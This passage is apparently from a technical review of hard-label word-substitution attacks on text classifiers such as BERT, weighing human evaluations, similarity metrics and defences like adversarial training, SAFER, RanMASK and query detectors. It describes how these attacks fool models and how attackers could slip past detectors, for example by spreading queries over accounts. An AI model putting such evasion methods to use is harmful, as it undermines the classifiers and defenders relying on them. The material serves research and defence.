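In the third doubtful case, "not definitely for kids" is clumsy but expresses much the same opinion as "not necessarily for kids". The review calls the film "weird, wonderful", which most people would take as positive, yet BERT first classified it as negative. Attackers start only from texts that the model classifies correctly, so the dataset must also label the review negative, unless the paper prints the two labels in the wrong order. If the dataset's label is wrong, the swap changed BERT's answer from wrong to right.

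Replacing "explorers" with "colonist" changes who sailed on the ship and leaves a singular noun after "a group of". The article is about the discovery of a 172-year-old wreck, which an editor could have filed under science or world news even before the swap. (TextHoaxer also changed "team" to "grouping".)

The other three examples do show faults in the classifiers. A question about antivirus software isn't about music, even if the word for the computer has changed. Asking for a percentage instead of a fraction changes the question, but the topic is still mathematics. "Rather nice" is fainter praise than "very nice", and TextHoaxer also replaced "great" with "noteworthy" later in the review, but the review still offers praise.

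Researchers presumably publish some of the better examples from their own attacks. Guo and colleagues also print worse ones from rival attacks, to show that LBA's are better. LeapAttack turned "Somehow manages to escape the shackles" into "Somehow stewardship to leakage the shackles". In a restaurant review that named the writer's favourite dish, TextHoaxer changed "would be the enchiladas" to "couldnt be the enchiladas", and LeapAttack replaced "mexican" with an ethnic slur.

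### What the attackers' own judges found

Maheshwary and colleagues took a random quarter of HLBB's adversarial examples on IMDB and SNLI, hid the labels and had people classify the texts. The judges gave the original label to 96% of the IMDB examples and 92% of the SNLI examples. They also rated grammar at 4.44 and 4.13 out of 5, and similarity at 0.93 and 0.90 on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1.

These are the most favourable human results for any hard-label attack. But the paper doesn't state how many judges took part, or how often they agreed with the dataset's labels on unaltered texts. The SNLI result is surprisingly high for a task where changing one noun can change the correct label.

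Ye and colleagues took five texts from each of MR, AG News, Yelp and IMDB, and asked people to rank six altered versions of each by similarity to the original, with ties allowed. TextHoaxer and HLBB both had an average rank of 3.39, TextFooler 3.43, and the lowest-ranked attack, TextBugger, 3.67. Ranking six texts at random gives an average of 3.5, so the judges saw little difference between the attacks. But on MR with BERT as the victim, the sentence encoder's similarity scores were more than ten points higher for TextHoaxer's texts than for TextFooler's.

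Ye and colleagues conclude that TextHoaxer's texts retain important semantic information. A ranking of the six versions can't show this, because one would come first even if all six had changed the meaning.

Yu and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label altered versions of 20 MR reviews and rate their similarity to the originals from 1 (very similar) to 5 (very different). TextHacker's texts averaged 1.9, TextHoaxer's 2.1 and HLBB's 2.4. Guo and colleagues had 10 volunteers label altered versions of 50 MR and 50 IMDB reviews, and had GPT-4o label texts produced by LBA and competing attacks. The table shows how often volunteers and GPT-4o gave the original label.

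| Attack | MR: Yu's volunteers | MR: Guo's volunteers | MR: GPT-4o | IMDB: Guo's volunteers | IMDB: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 79.0% | 62.8% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 61.0% |
| TextHoaxer | 81.5% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 88.6% | 88.8% |
| LeapAttack | – | 67.5% | 65.5% | 86.9% | 88.9% |
| HQA-Attack | – | 65.2% | 62.4% | 88.3% | 89.3% |
| TextHacker | 84.5% | – | – | – | – |
| LBA | – | 70.4% | 66.2% | 90.6% | 91.9% |

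Yu and colleagues' study included only 20 reviews, so each review counts for five percentage points. TextHacker's lead over HLBB is a difference of about one review.

Volunteers gave the original label more often in the study by Yu and colleagues than in the one by Guo and colleagues, possibly because Yu's team allowed only four synonyms per word and capped the changes at 25%. HLBB's low score on IMDB in the later study is probably due to the apparently faulty run described earlier.

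On one-sentence reviews, Guo and colleagues' volunteers disagreed with the original label for about 30% of the texts altered by LBA and for a larger share of those altered by the other attacks. With 100 queries, LBA flips BERT's label on 93.6% of the MR reviews that BERT had classified correctly. Counting only the texts that people still label as before lowers the success rate to about 66%. That figure may be slightly too low, since some volunteers would also have disagreed with the labels of the unaltered reviews.

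GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the unaltered MR reviews correctly, compared with 66.2% of the versions altered by LBA. On long reviews, which tend to repeat the writer's opinion, its accuracy fell much less, from 98.4% to 94.7% on Yelp and from 93.3% to 91.9% on IMDB.

Using a language model as the judge is risky, because these attacks can fool GPT-4o too. When it gives a different label, either the meaning has changed or GPT-4o has made the same mistake as BERT. The volunteers' results on MR are only slightly higher than GPT-4o's, though, which suggests that many of these short texts really did become misleading. (The comparison is rough because GPT-4o labelled texts from smaller query budgets.)

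GPT-4o also rated whether it could fully understand each text. It rated 38% of LBA's MR texts, 68% of its IMDB texts and 16% of its AG News texts as fully understandable. The rates for the other attacks were lower. Guo and colleagues don't give rates for unaltered texts, so it isn't clear how much the attacks reduced understanding.

### Where the word vectors go wrong

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the words that attackers choose from. They took the words TextFooler had replaced in AG News articles, listed the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of each, and looked them up in WordNet. An average list had:

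- 0.22 synonyms in the sense that the article used;
- 1.01 synonyms in some other sense;
- 1.55 other forms of the same word, such as a different tense;
- no antonyms;
- 27.22 words in none of these groups.

Counter-fitting therefore keeps antonyms out, as its designers intended, but it doesn't fill the lists with synonyms. Chiang and Lee consider most of the remaining 27 words unrelated to the original. Their judgement may be too harsh, because WordNet's synonym sets are narrow and nobody rated those words by hand. But HLBB takes 50 neighbours instead of 30, and the extra 20 are further from the original word.

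Counter-fitting also doesn't separate words by strength or tone, so words that differ only in degree, such as "very" and "rather", can stay close. "Intense" and "ponderous" both suggest weight, but only "ponderous" is a criticism when applied to a film.

A stricter similarity threshold helps only to a limited extent. Chiang and Lee measured how well the cosine between word vectors separates correct synonyms from each kind of bad substitute, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random. It scored 0.98 for antonyms but only 0.63 for synonyms in the wrong sense. For other forms of the same word it scored 0.43, which is worse than random. A form such as "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than any true synonym is, so raising the threshold favours grammatical errors over synonyms.

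Part-of-speech filters miss some of these errors. "Explorers" and "colonist" are both nouns, so a filter that ignores number accepts the swap.

### Where the sentence encoder goes wrong

Sentence encoders hardly react to antonyms. Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words in news articles, using one kind of substitute at a time, and measured similarity to the original with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. Even with random common words, the similarity mostly stayed above 0.80, and attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The scores for different kinds of substitute overlapped so much that no threshold could separate good swaps from bad ones.

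According to Chiang and Lee, most encoders aren't trained to tell apart sentences that share nearly all their words, and word-substitution attacks produce such sentences. The problem is worse in longer texts, where each swap changes a smaller share of the words. An altered IMDB review can therefore have a similarity of 0.9 or more to the original even if a substitute reverses one of its claims.

### Optimising the score that the paper reports

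HLBB, TextHoaxer and HQA-Attack choose between candidate texts by Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) similarity, so it is circular for their papers to report USE similarity as evidence of quality. Suppose the encoder's score for each of 50 synonyms is its true closeness plus some error. An attacker who picks the highest-scoring synonym will tend to pick one whose score is too high, so the final score will overstate closeness on average. Searching more thoroughly makes this worse, because the error in the highest score tends to grow as more candidates are scored.

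In their main results, Guo and colleagues compare the quality of the attacks' texts only on the four measures that make up LBA's own quality score, using the same tools, including the grammar checker LanguageTool. LBA's lead shows that it optimises these measures well, but the volunteers' labels are better evidence of quality because the attack had no access to them.

The human studies fit this explanation. TextHoaxer's USE score on MR was almost five points higher than HLBB's, yet the judges ranked the two equally. TextHacker doesn't use the encoder in its search, and its USE score on IMDB was lower than those of the other two, but volunteers rated its MR texts as the most similar to the originals. However, both human studies are small, and the second comparison uses scores on long IMDB reviews but ratings of short MR ones.

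### Independent tests with stricter limits

Jin and colleagues present TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning, grammar and the label people would give. Several independent groups have tested this claim. They studied soft-label attacks, but their results probably apply to hard-label attacks too, because TextFooler uses the same kind of synonym set as most hard-label attacks and screens the synonyms more strictly than HLBB does.

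Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to rate how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler's texts and 2.70 for those of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. Morris and colleagues consider 4 ("agree") the lowest acceptable average.

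They then raised the minimum cosine between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9, required a USE similarity of at least 0.98, and rejected any swap that LanguageTool flagged as introducing an error. These limits nearly eliminated TextFooler's success against BERT:

| Dataset | Success before | Success after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
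| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not tested | not tested |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not tested | not tested |

Removing the limit on word similarity raised the attack success rate the most, to between 53% and 87% depending on the dataset. Removing the limit on sentence similarity raised it to between 23% and 45%, and removing the grammar check added less than two percentage points.

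Under the same strict limits on MR, the genetic search succeeded only slightly more often than TextFooler's search (12.0% of texts versus 10.6%), even though it used an average of 4,432 queries rather than 27. The genetic search also had access to the model's scores, which a hard-label attack lacks, so a hard-label attack is unlikely to do much better with the same synonyms.

The strict limits probably also exclude some good adversarial examples, since people accept many substitutes with a cosine similarity below 0.9, so the share of valid attacks is likely higher than the "after" column shows. Some attacks still succeed within the limits. In one MR example, replacing "Skip the film" with "Skip the films" changed BERT's prediction from negative to positive, although the advice is the same.

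### Rating one swap at a time

In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers single substitutions from four attacks on BERT, with 100 word pairs per attack and another 100 swaps in short passages. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each change preserved the meaning. TextFooler did best, but only 22% of its word pairs and 24% of its swaps in context scored above 5 ("somewhat agree").

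BAE, which uses a language model to propose substitutes, did worst. Only 3% of its swaps scored above 5 in context, even though its USE threshold of 0.936 was the strictest of the four. Across all four attacks, however, swaps with higher USE scores were more likely to be acceptable.

To estimate how many whole texts keep their meaning, Hauser and colleagues required every swap in a text to be acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable swaps and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, then

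share of valid attacks ≈ Σ p(i) qⁱ.

With q = 0.24, a text with one change has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two changes has about a 6% chance, and one with three has a 1.4% chance. On average, an estimated 4% or so of TextFooler's attacks and about 1% of BAE's are valid. The paper therefore claims that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too high, partly because readers probably object more to several changes together. But the estimate could also be too low, because some texts have better synonyms available than others. Suppose 48% of swaps are acceptable in half the texts and none are in the other half. The average is still 24%, but 11.5% of texts with two changes would be valid, twice what the formula gives.

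Attacks that change very few words also do better under this calculation. PivotAttack usually replaces only one word in an MR review, so about a quarter of its successful attacks on those reviews would be valid if its synonyms were as good as TextFooler's.

The wording of the question probably explains part of the gap between these results and the attackers' own. Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two texts "similar" because they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. Hauser and colleagues add that people comparing two long documents won't check the details. Both objections apply to the high similarity ratings for HLBB's IMDB texts, which differ from the originals in about seven words out of 215.

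### Does a change in meaning change the label?

Hauser and colleagues ask whether an altered text keeps its meaning. But when an attack changes a correct prediction, the new prediction is wrong as long as the text's correct label stays the same, and preserving the label is easier than preserving the meaning. The largest human study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), measured both. It surveyed 378 people about nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers, using texts of at most 50 words.

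Participants gave the dataset's label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. The rate for altered texts varied widely between attacks. TextFooler's texts got the dataset's label 85.9% of the time, not significantly less often than unaltered texts. A faster version of the genetic attack, which also uses counter-fitted vectors, reached 84.2%. BAE and CLARE, which take their substitutes from language models, scored 55.4%, close to chance.

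Participants rated how well TextFooler's texts preserved the meaning at only 2.47 out of 4, but the texts mostly kept their sentiment. This is the best evidence that synonym attacks reveal real faults in sentiment classifiers. It also means the success rates under Morris and colleagues' limits understate those faults, since a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly positive. Entailment labels depend more on exact meaning, and none of these independent studies had people label altered entailment pairs.

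Hard-label attacks may preserve meaning less well than TextFooler. HLBB sets no minimum similarity between a word and its substitute, and volunteers in Guo and colleagues' study gave the original label to only 63% to 70% of the altered MR texts. That study had no unaltered texts for comparison, so differences between its volunteers and TextFooler's judges could explain part of the gap between the two attacks' results.

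Participants suspected that a computer had changed 60.3% of the altered texts, compared with 21.4% of the unaltered texts. The figure for TextFooler was 61.5%. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that such suspicion makes the attacks impractical where people read the text, since a phishing email with strange vocabulary may get past a filter but fail to deceive anyone. Suspicion matters much less if the aim is only to find a classifier's errors.

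### The attackers' reply

Yu and colleagues accept that TextHacker's USE scores are slightly lower than its rivals', but argue that similarity is only one part of quality. TextHacker changed fewer words on IMDB than HLBB or TextHoaxer, and it increased grammatical errors less, as measured with LanguageTool (0.4%, compared with 0.6% for both). Maheshwary and colleagues report that HLBB raised the grammatical error rate on SNLI by 3.7%, while TextFooler raised it by 9.7%.

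The grammar figures are weak support because LanguageTool misses many of the errors these attacks introduce. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then found only 0.97 errors per text. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people thought 40.6% of the altered texts contained new grammatical errors, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%.

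A low perturbation rate is better evidence, but only that the text looks natural. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that texts with more changed words seemed more suspicious and less clear to people, but the number of changes had no measurable effect on whether people gave the original label. A single swap can change the correct label, as "skating" did, and a review with several poor synonyms may still be obviously positive.

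## Defences and what they cost the attacker

A defender can interfere with a hard-label attack by retraining the model so that random synonyms are less likely to flip the label, processing the input so that synonyms look alike to the classifier, or limiting or adding noise to the answers so that each query is less useful. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) complained in *Searching for an Effective Defender* that nobody had systematically compared defences under the same attack. This is still a problem for hard-label attacks, because most tests of defences use attacks that see the model's scores.

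### Retraining on adversarial examples

Maheshwary and colleagues attacked BERT with HLBB on 10% of the training texts from IMDB and SNLI, added the adversarial examples to the training data and retrained the model. When they attacked the retrained model with HLBB, after-attack accuracy was "15%" higher and the perturbation rate "10%" higher than before retraining.

The 15% rise in after-attack accuracy is probably in percentage points. Accuracy was originally 1.1% on IMDB and 5.2% on SNLI, so a relative rise of 15% would be less than one point on either. The 10% rise in perturbation rate can't be in points on SNLI, because it would take the average from 16.7% to 26.7%, above the 25% limit on each text. It could be a relative rise, to about 18.4%.

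If accuracy on unaltered texts stayed the same, HLBB still succeeded on about 82% of the IMDB reviews and 77% of the SNLI pairs. The test also favours the defence, because the defender trained on examples from the same attack. Making those examples takes a lot of computing, about 12 million queries for 1,200 IMDB training reviews at HLBB's usual 10,000 queries per review.

In *LeapAttack*, Ye and colleagues attacked models trained with HotFlip. In this training, the defender uses the model's gradients to find damaging changes to texts, then trains the model on the altered texts. The last two columns give the share of words that LeapAttack changed.

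| Dataset and victim | After-attack accuracy, undefended | With HotFlip | Success rate with HotFlip | Words changed, undefended | With HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, WordCNN | 1.4% | 6.1% | 93% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| AG News, WordLSTM | 5.7% | 7.3% | 92% | 11.2% | 7.1% |
| IMDB, WordCNN | 0.0% | 6.3% | 93% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| IMDB, WordLSTM | 0.3% | 10.3% | 88% | 2.7% | 2.6% |

The HotFlip defence is weak, because the attacker still succeeds about nine times out of ten and, on AG News, needs fewer changes than against the undefended model. The defence may not have caused that drop, though, since the two models probably differ in other ways. The defended models came from another project's code, and the defended WordLSTM classified 94.3% of unaltered news items correctly, compared with 90.2% for the undefended one.

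HotFlip training fails here because it covers only a few of the many altered versions of each text that the attacker can choose. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, make this objection to adversarial training in general and add that the trained models often fail against attacks stronger than those used in training.

Defences that change how BERT is trained, such as HotFlip and DNE, protected it better than SHIELD in the *HQA-Attack* experiments on AG News. DNE trains the model on random points between the vectors of a word and its synonyms. SHIELD replaces the model's last layer with several prediction heads and picks among them at random. With 1,000 queries per text, BERT's accuracy after the attack was 2.8% with no defence, 21.7% with HotFlip, 18.6% with DNE and 12.6% with SHIELD. Even with HotFlip, the attacker fools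 BERT on roughly three-quarters of the texts it would otherwise classify correctly.

Successful attacks did not change more words on average when the classifier was defended. HQA-Attack changed 11.0% of the words with no defence and between 9.8% and 10.2% with the three defences. These averages leave out failed attacks, so the defences may have made individual texts somewhat harder to attack.

An attacker who knew about the defence could draw new synonyms whenever the random start failed, as TextHacker does. Neither paper describes adding this step to its attacks.

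### Making synonyms look alike

Synonym encoding gives all the words in a cluster of synonyms the same code, so swapping one for another does not change the classifier's input, however many queries the attacker makes.

In the toy example, suppose "great" and all its synonyms share a code with weight 2. The attacker can still replace "film" with "flick" (−0.5), "moving" with "touching" (0.3) and "story" with "tale" (−0.2). The sum is 2 − 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.6, which is above the threshold of 1.4, so this attack fails. But the model now scores "fine" the same as "great", although "fine" is fainter praise. The defence fails if the attacker's synonym set contains words outside the defender's cluster.

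Other defences keep separate vectors but train the model to give the same answer across a word's neighbourhood. ASCC trains on damaging points in the region spanned by a word and its synonyms. Interval bound propagation (IBP) puts a box around the vectors of the permitted words and computes the range of values each layer can output. It then trains the model to keep the worst case on the correct side of the decision boundary. GBM instead penalises the model if its output can change quickly as its input changes, and S-GBT also penalises rapid changes in that rate.

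*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) compared these defences on a convolutional network trained on IMDB. PWWS and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues both use the model's scores.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Accuracy under PWWS | Under the genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Synonym encoding | 87.6% | 62.2% | 63.5% |
| ASCC | 84.8% | 74.0% | 75.5% |
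| IBP | 81.7% | 75.9% | 76.0% |
| GBM | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| S-GBT | 79.4% | 80.3% | 83.0% |

Synonym encoding stops most of the attacks and lowers accuracy on unaltered reviews by two percentage points. S-GBT lowers it by about ten points on this network, although Bouri and colleagues call its clean accuracy competitive. On a recurrent network, the drop with S-GBT was 0.7 points.

S-GBT appears more accurate under attack than on unaltered reviews because Bouri and colleagues measure accuracy under attack only on reviews that the model already classifies correctly. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all reviews that the model would get right under PWWS. On this network, that share is 64% for S-GBT and 69% for GBM, so GBM, the older defence, is better overall. On the recurrent network, S-GBT leads by 76% to 69%.

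The paper also calls its results "certified robust accuracy", but they only measure accuracy against three particular attacks, and a different attack could do better. All three attacks used standard implementations and had access to the models' scores, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harder these defences make a hard-label attack. It is encouraging that the defences hold up against attackers with more information, but hard-label attacks sometimes find adversarial examples that score-based ones miss.

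### A guarantee from random synonyms

A certified defence comes with a proof that no permitted substitution can change the label of a given text. The proof holds against hard-label attacks with any query budget, as long as the attacker makes only permitted substitutions.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gets its guarantee from randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of the text, replaces each word in each copy with a random member of a larger set of related words, and returns the label that most copies receive. A word and its synonym share most of their related words, so an attacker who swaps one for the other changes the random copies very little.

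Let Pₓ be the set for word x. The overlap for that word is

qₓ = the smallest value of |Pₓ ∩ Pₓ'| ÷ |Pₓ| over all permitted synonyms x'.

If the attacker may change R words, the defender multiplies the R smallest overlaps in the text and subtracts the product from 1 to get q. No permitted change can then shift the share of copies with any label by more than q. The label is therefore safe if

g(y) − g(y_B) − 2q > 0,

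where g(y) is the share of copies with the correct label and g(y_B) is the share with the runner-up. The factor of two is there because the attacker might lower one share and raise the other.

Suppose the attacker can change two words, with overlaps of 0.9 and 0.8. Then q = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, and the correct label needs a lead of more than 56 percentage points. A split of 85% to 15% is enough, but 75% to 25% is not. The defender estimates the shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high confidence (99%, for example).

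The bound gets worse quickly as the number of changes grows. If every overlap were 0.99, the defender could certify at most 68 changed words even if all the copies had the correct label. SAFER can still certify IMDB reviews in experiments that let the attacker change every word, because of how it builds its sets. The defender links words through chains of synonyms and, if a chain has fewer than K members, uses the whole chain as the set for each of them. Those words have an overlap of exactly 1, so swapping one for another doesn't weaken the bound. For these words, SAFER works much like synonym encoding with a random code.

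A larger K includes more complete chains, which strengthens the guarantee but makes the random copies less faithful to the text. For a convolutional network on IMDB, the results were:

| K | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With K = 100, smoothing lowers accuracy on unaltered text only slightly. BERT reached a certified accuracy of 87.35%, while TextFooler cut the accuracy of an undefended BERT from 91% to 20.1%. Certified accuracy was much lower on Amazon reviews, where a convolutional network reached only 24.9%, although the best IBP baseline reached only 14.0%.

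SAFER's guarantee covers only swaps between its own synonyms, which have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. HLBB takes the 50 nearest neighbours with no minimum similarity, so a single swap can fall outside the guarantee, though the model may still resist it. Zeng and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms.

### A guarantee from random masking

Zeng and colleagues avoid this assumption in RanMASK by hiding words instead of replacing them. The defender makes many copies of the text with most of the words masked and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions on them. If an attacker has changed only a few words, most copies will hide some or all of those words.

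For a text of h words in which the attacker changes d and each copy keeps k, the share of copies labelled c can fall by at most βΔ, where

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) ÷ C(h, k).

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b words from a, so Δ is the probability that a copy shows at least one changed word. β is the share of those copies that got label c before the attack. The defender certifies the label if

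p_c(x) − βΔ > 0.5,

using a cautious estimate of p_c(x), the share of copies of the original text with label c.

Masking 90% of the words in a 43-word news item leaves four visible. If the attacker changes five words, a masked copy hides all five with probability 0.60. The left side of the condition is the probability that a copy hides all five and gets the correct label, so it can't exceed 0.60. For it to pass 0.5, the classifier has to label at least 84% of the copies that hide all five correctly, from four words each. Zeng and colleagues certify more than half of AG News texts against any five changed words, and more than half of the short film reviews in SST-2 against any two.

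Five words is close to the average number that LeapAttack changes in an AG News item. The guarantee wouldn't stop an attacker willing to keep all the changes from the random start, which average about 19 words.

According to *MaskPure* (2024), raising the share of masked words from 40% to 90% lowers RanMASK's accuracy on AG News from 96.2% to 91.1% and raises the median number of certified changes from one to five. The median of one is puzzling, because 40% masking hides a given word in only 40% of copies. The left side of the condition is therefore at most 0.4, and the defender can't certify even one change. The reported median must come from a different calculation or a poor estimate of β.

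A guarantee against arbitrary changes can also be too strong. Changing two words in a short review may reverse its meaning, for example by turning "good" into "bad". A classifier that provably keeps the same label after any two changes must then mislabel either the original review or the changed one. SAFER has less of this problem because its guarantee covers only synonyms.

### Certificates for language models

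Smoothing needs only the model's labels, so a defender can use it with a language model accessed through an interface. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to ChatGPT-3.5. The method generates 1,000 altered copies of each text, keeps those in the largest cluster of similar meanings, and takes a vote on the label. It certified predictions against an average of 1.58 changed words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News.

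These certificates are weaker than they look. CluCERT first uses a language model to drop less informative words, and the certified number applies to the shortened text, but a swap in the full text could change which words remain. The proof also assumes that masking a changed word leads to the same replacement as masking the original word. But CluCERT replaces a masked word with one of its synonyms, so the attacker's change can affect the replacement.

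Wang and colleagues also attacked Vicuna with this defence in place. With default settings, TextBugger succeeded on 41.3% of SST-2 texts and DeepWordBug on 31.2%. Neither is a hard-label attack, and the default settings are not adapted to the defence's random copies or clustering.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related defence in which a denoiser repairs the randomly altered text before classification. Repair can let the defender add more noise without losing as much accuracy, but it requires more computation. If the defender uses 1,000 copies per answer, an attacker who sends 1,000 queries makes it classify a million texts. The defender can use fewer copies for everyday answers and large samples only for certification, but the everyday votes are then less stable.

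### Limiting and watching the queries

A rate limit restricts the number of queries an attacker can make and leaves the classifier unchanged. Ye and colleagues mention that Microsoft's Azure text service allowed 5,000 free requests a month in 2022. That allowance is enough for LeapAttack to converge on BERT for six MR reviews or one IMDB review. An attacker who needs only 50 queries per text could attack 100 MR reviews.

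Moderate rate limits seem to do little against hard-label attacks. Capping the number of queries in an experiment has much the same effect as a rate limit, and LBA did almost as well with 50 queries per MR review as with 150. To be effective, a limit would have to be so low that the attack's random start often fails, which would also inconvenience ordinary users.

The defender can look for streams of near-identical texts instead of counting queries. Researchers have studied this mainly for image classifiers, where a detector stores recent queries and flags an account when its new queries are too similar to its earlier ones. Hard-label text attacks should be easy to detect this way. When an attacker using HLBB tries 50 synonyms in one position of a 43-word news item, all 50 queries share the other 42 words.

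The detector has to react quickly. With HLBB's cap on the random start, finding an adversarial version of a 20-word review and restoring original words takes at most 17 queries. A detector that waits for 20 similar texts would stop the later search for better synonyms only after the attacker had a usable result. Reacting after five similar texts might block people who are editing a draft.

Attackers could adapt by spreading their queries over several accounts or mixing them with unrelated texts. Some attacks might avoid detection without adapting. PivotAttack, for example, uses many of its queries on copies of the text with random words masked. If each copy keeps half the words, two copies share only about a quarter of the original words, so a near-duplicate detector could miss them, though a filter for broken sentences might catch them. None of the attack comparisons discussed so far includes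 a near-duplicate detector, so its effect on these attacks is unknown.

### Randomised answers

A defender can also make the model's labels less reliable. This especially affects restoration, because the attacker acts on a single label after each restored word. One wrong label can end the pass too early or make the attacker accept a text that no longer fools the model. If 5% of labels are wrong, the chance that 20 in a row are right is 36%.

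Smoothing produces this noise mainly near the decision boundary, where it hurts the attacker most because restoration takes the text there. Random copies of a text near the boundary often get different labels, while nearly all copies of a text far from it get the same one. Suppose the defender classifies one random copy per query and 60% of the copies of some text get the wrong label. The attacker needs roughly 70 repeated queries to be reasonably sure that more than half of all copies get the wrong label. A budget of 1,000 queries would then cover about 14 such texts.

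A defender who classifies one randomly altered copy of the text per query gives ordinary users, as well as attackers, less reliable answers. Voting over 1,000 copies removes most of this noise, but the attacker can then trust nearly every label again. The defender might instead fix the random choices for each text, so that repeating a query always gives the same answer. This stops the attacker from averaging out the noise, but a text that flips the label by luck then flips it every time.

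The test of SHIELD is the most direct evidence on randomness as a defence against hard-label attacks, and SHIELD did worst of the three defences tested on BERT. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of SHIELD's random choices from the effect of its training. *HQA-Attack* doesn't mention querying the finished texts again. If the experimenters checked each text only once, some of the attack's successes may have been due to chance, and the 12.6% result may understate how well SHIELD works.

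The defender can also use randomness to detect finished adversarial examples. The detector by Wang, Xiong and He replaces random words with synonyms, takes a vote over the copies, and flags the text if the vote disagrees with the original label. Hard-label attacks should be vulnerable to this because restoring original words leaves their texts close to the decision boundary. An attacker who knew about the detector could stop restoring words earlier, or test ten random variants of each candidate and keep only candidates whose variants mostly stay misclassified. The first option leaves more changed words in the text, and the second takes about ten times as many queries.
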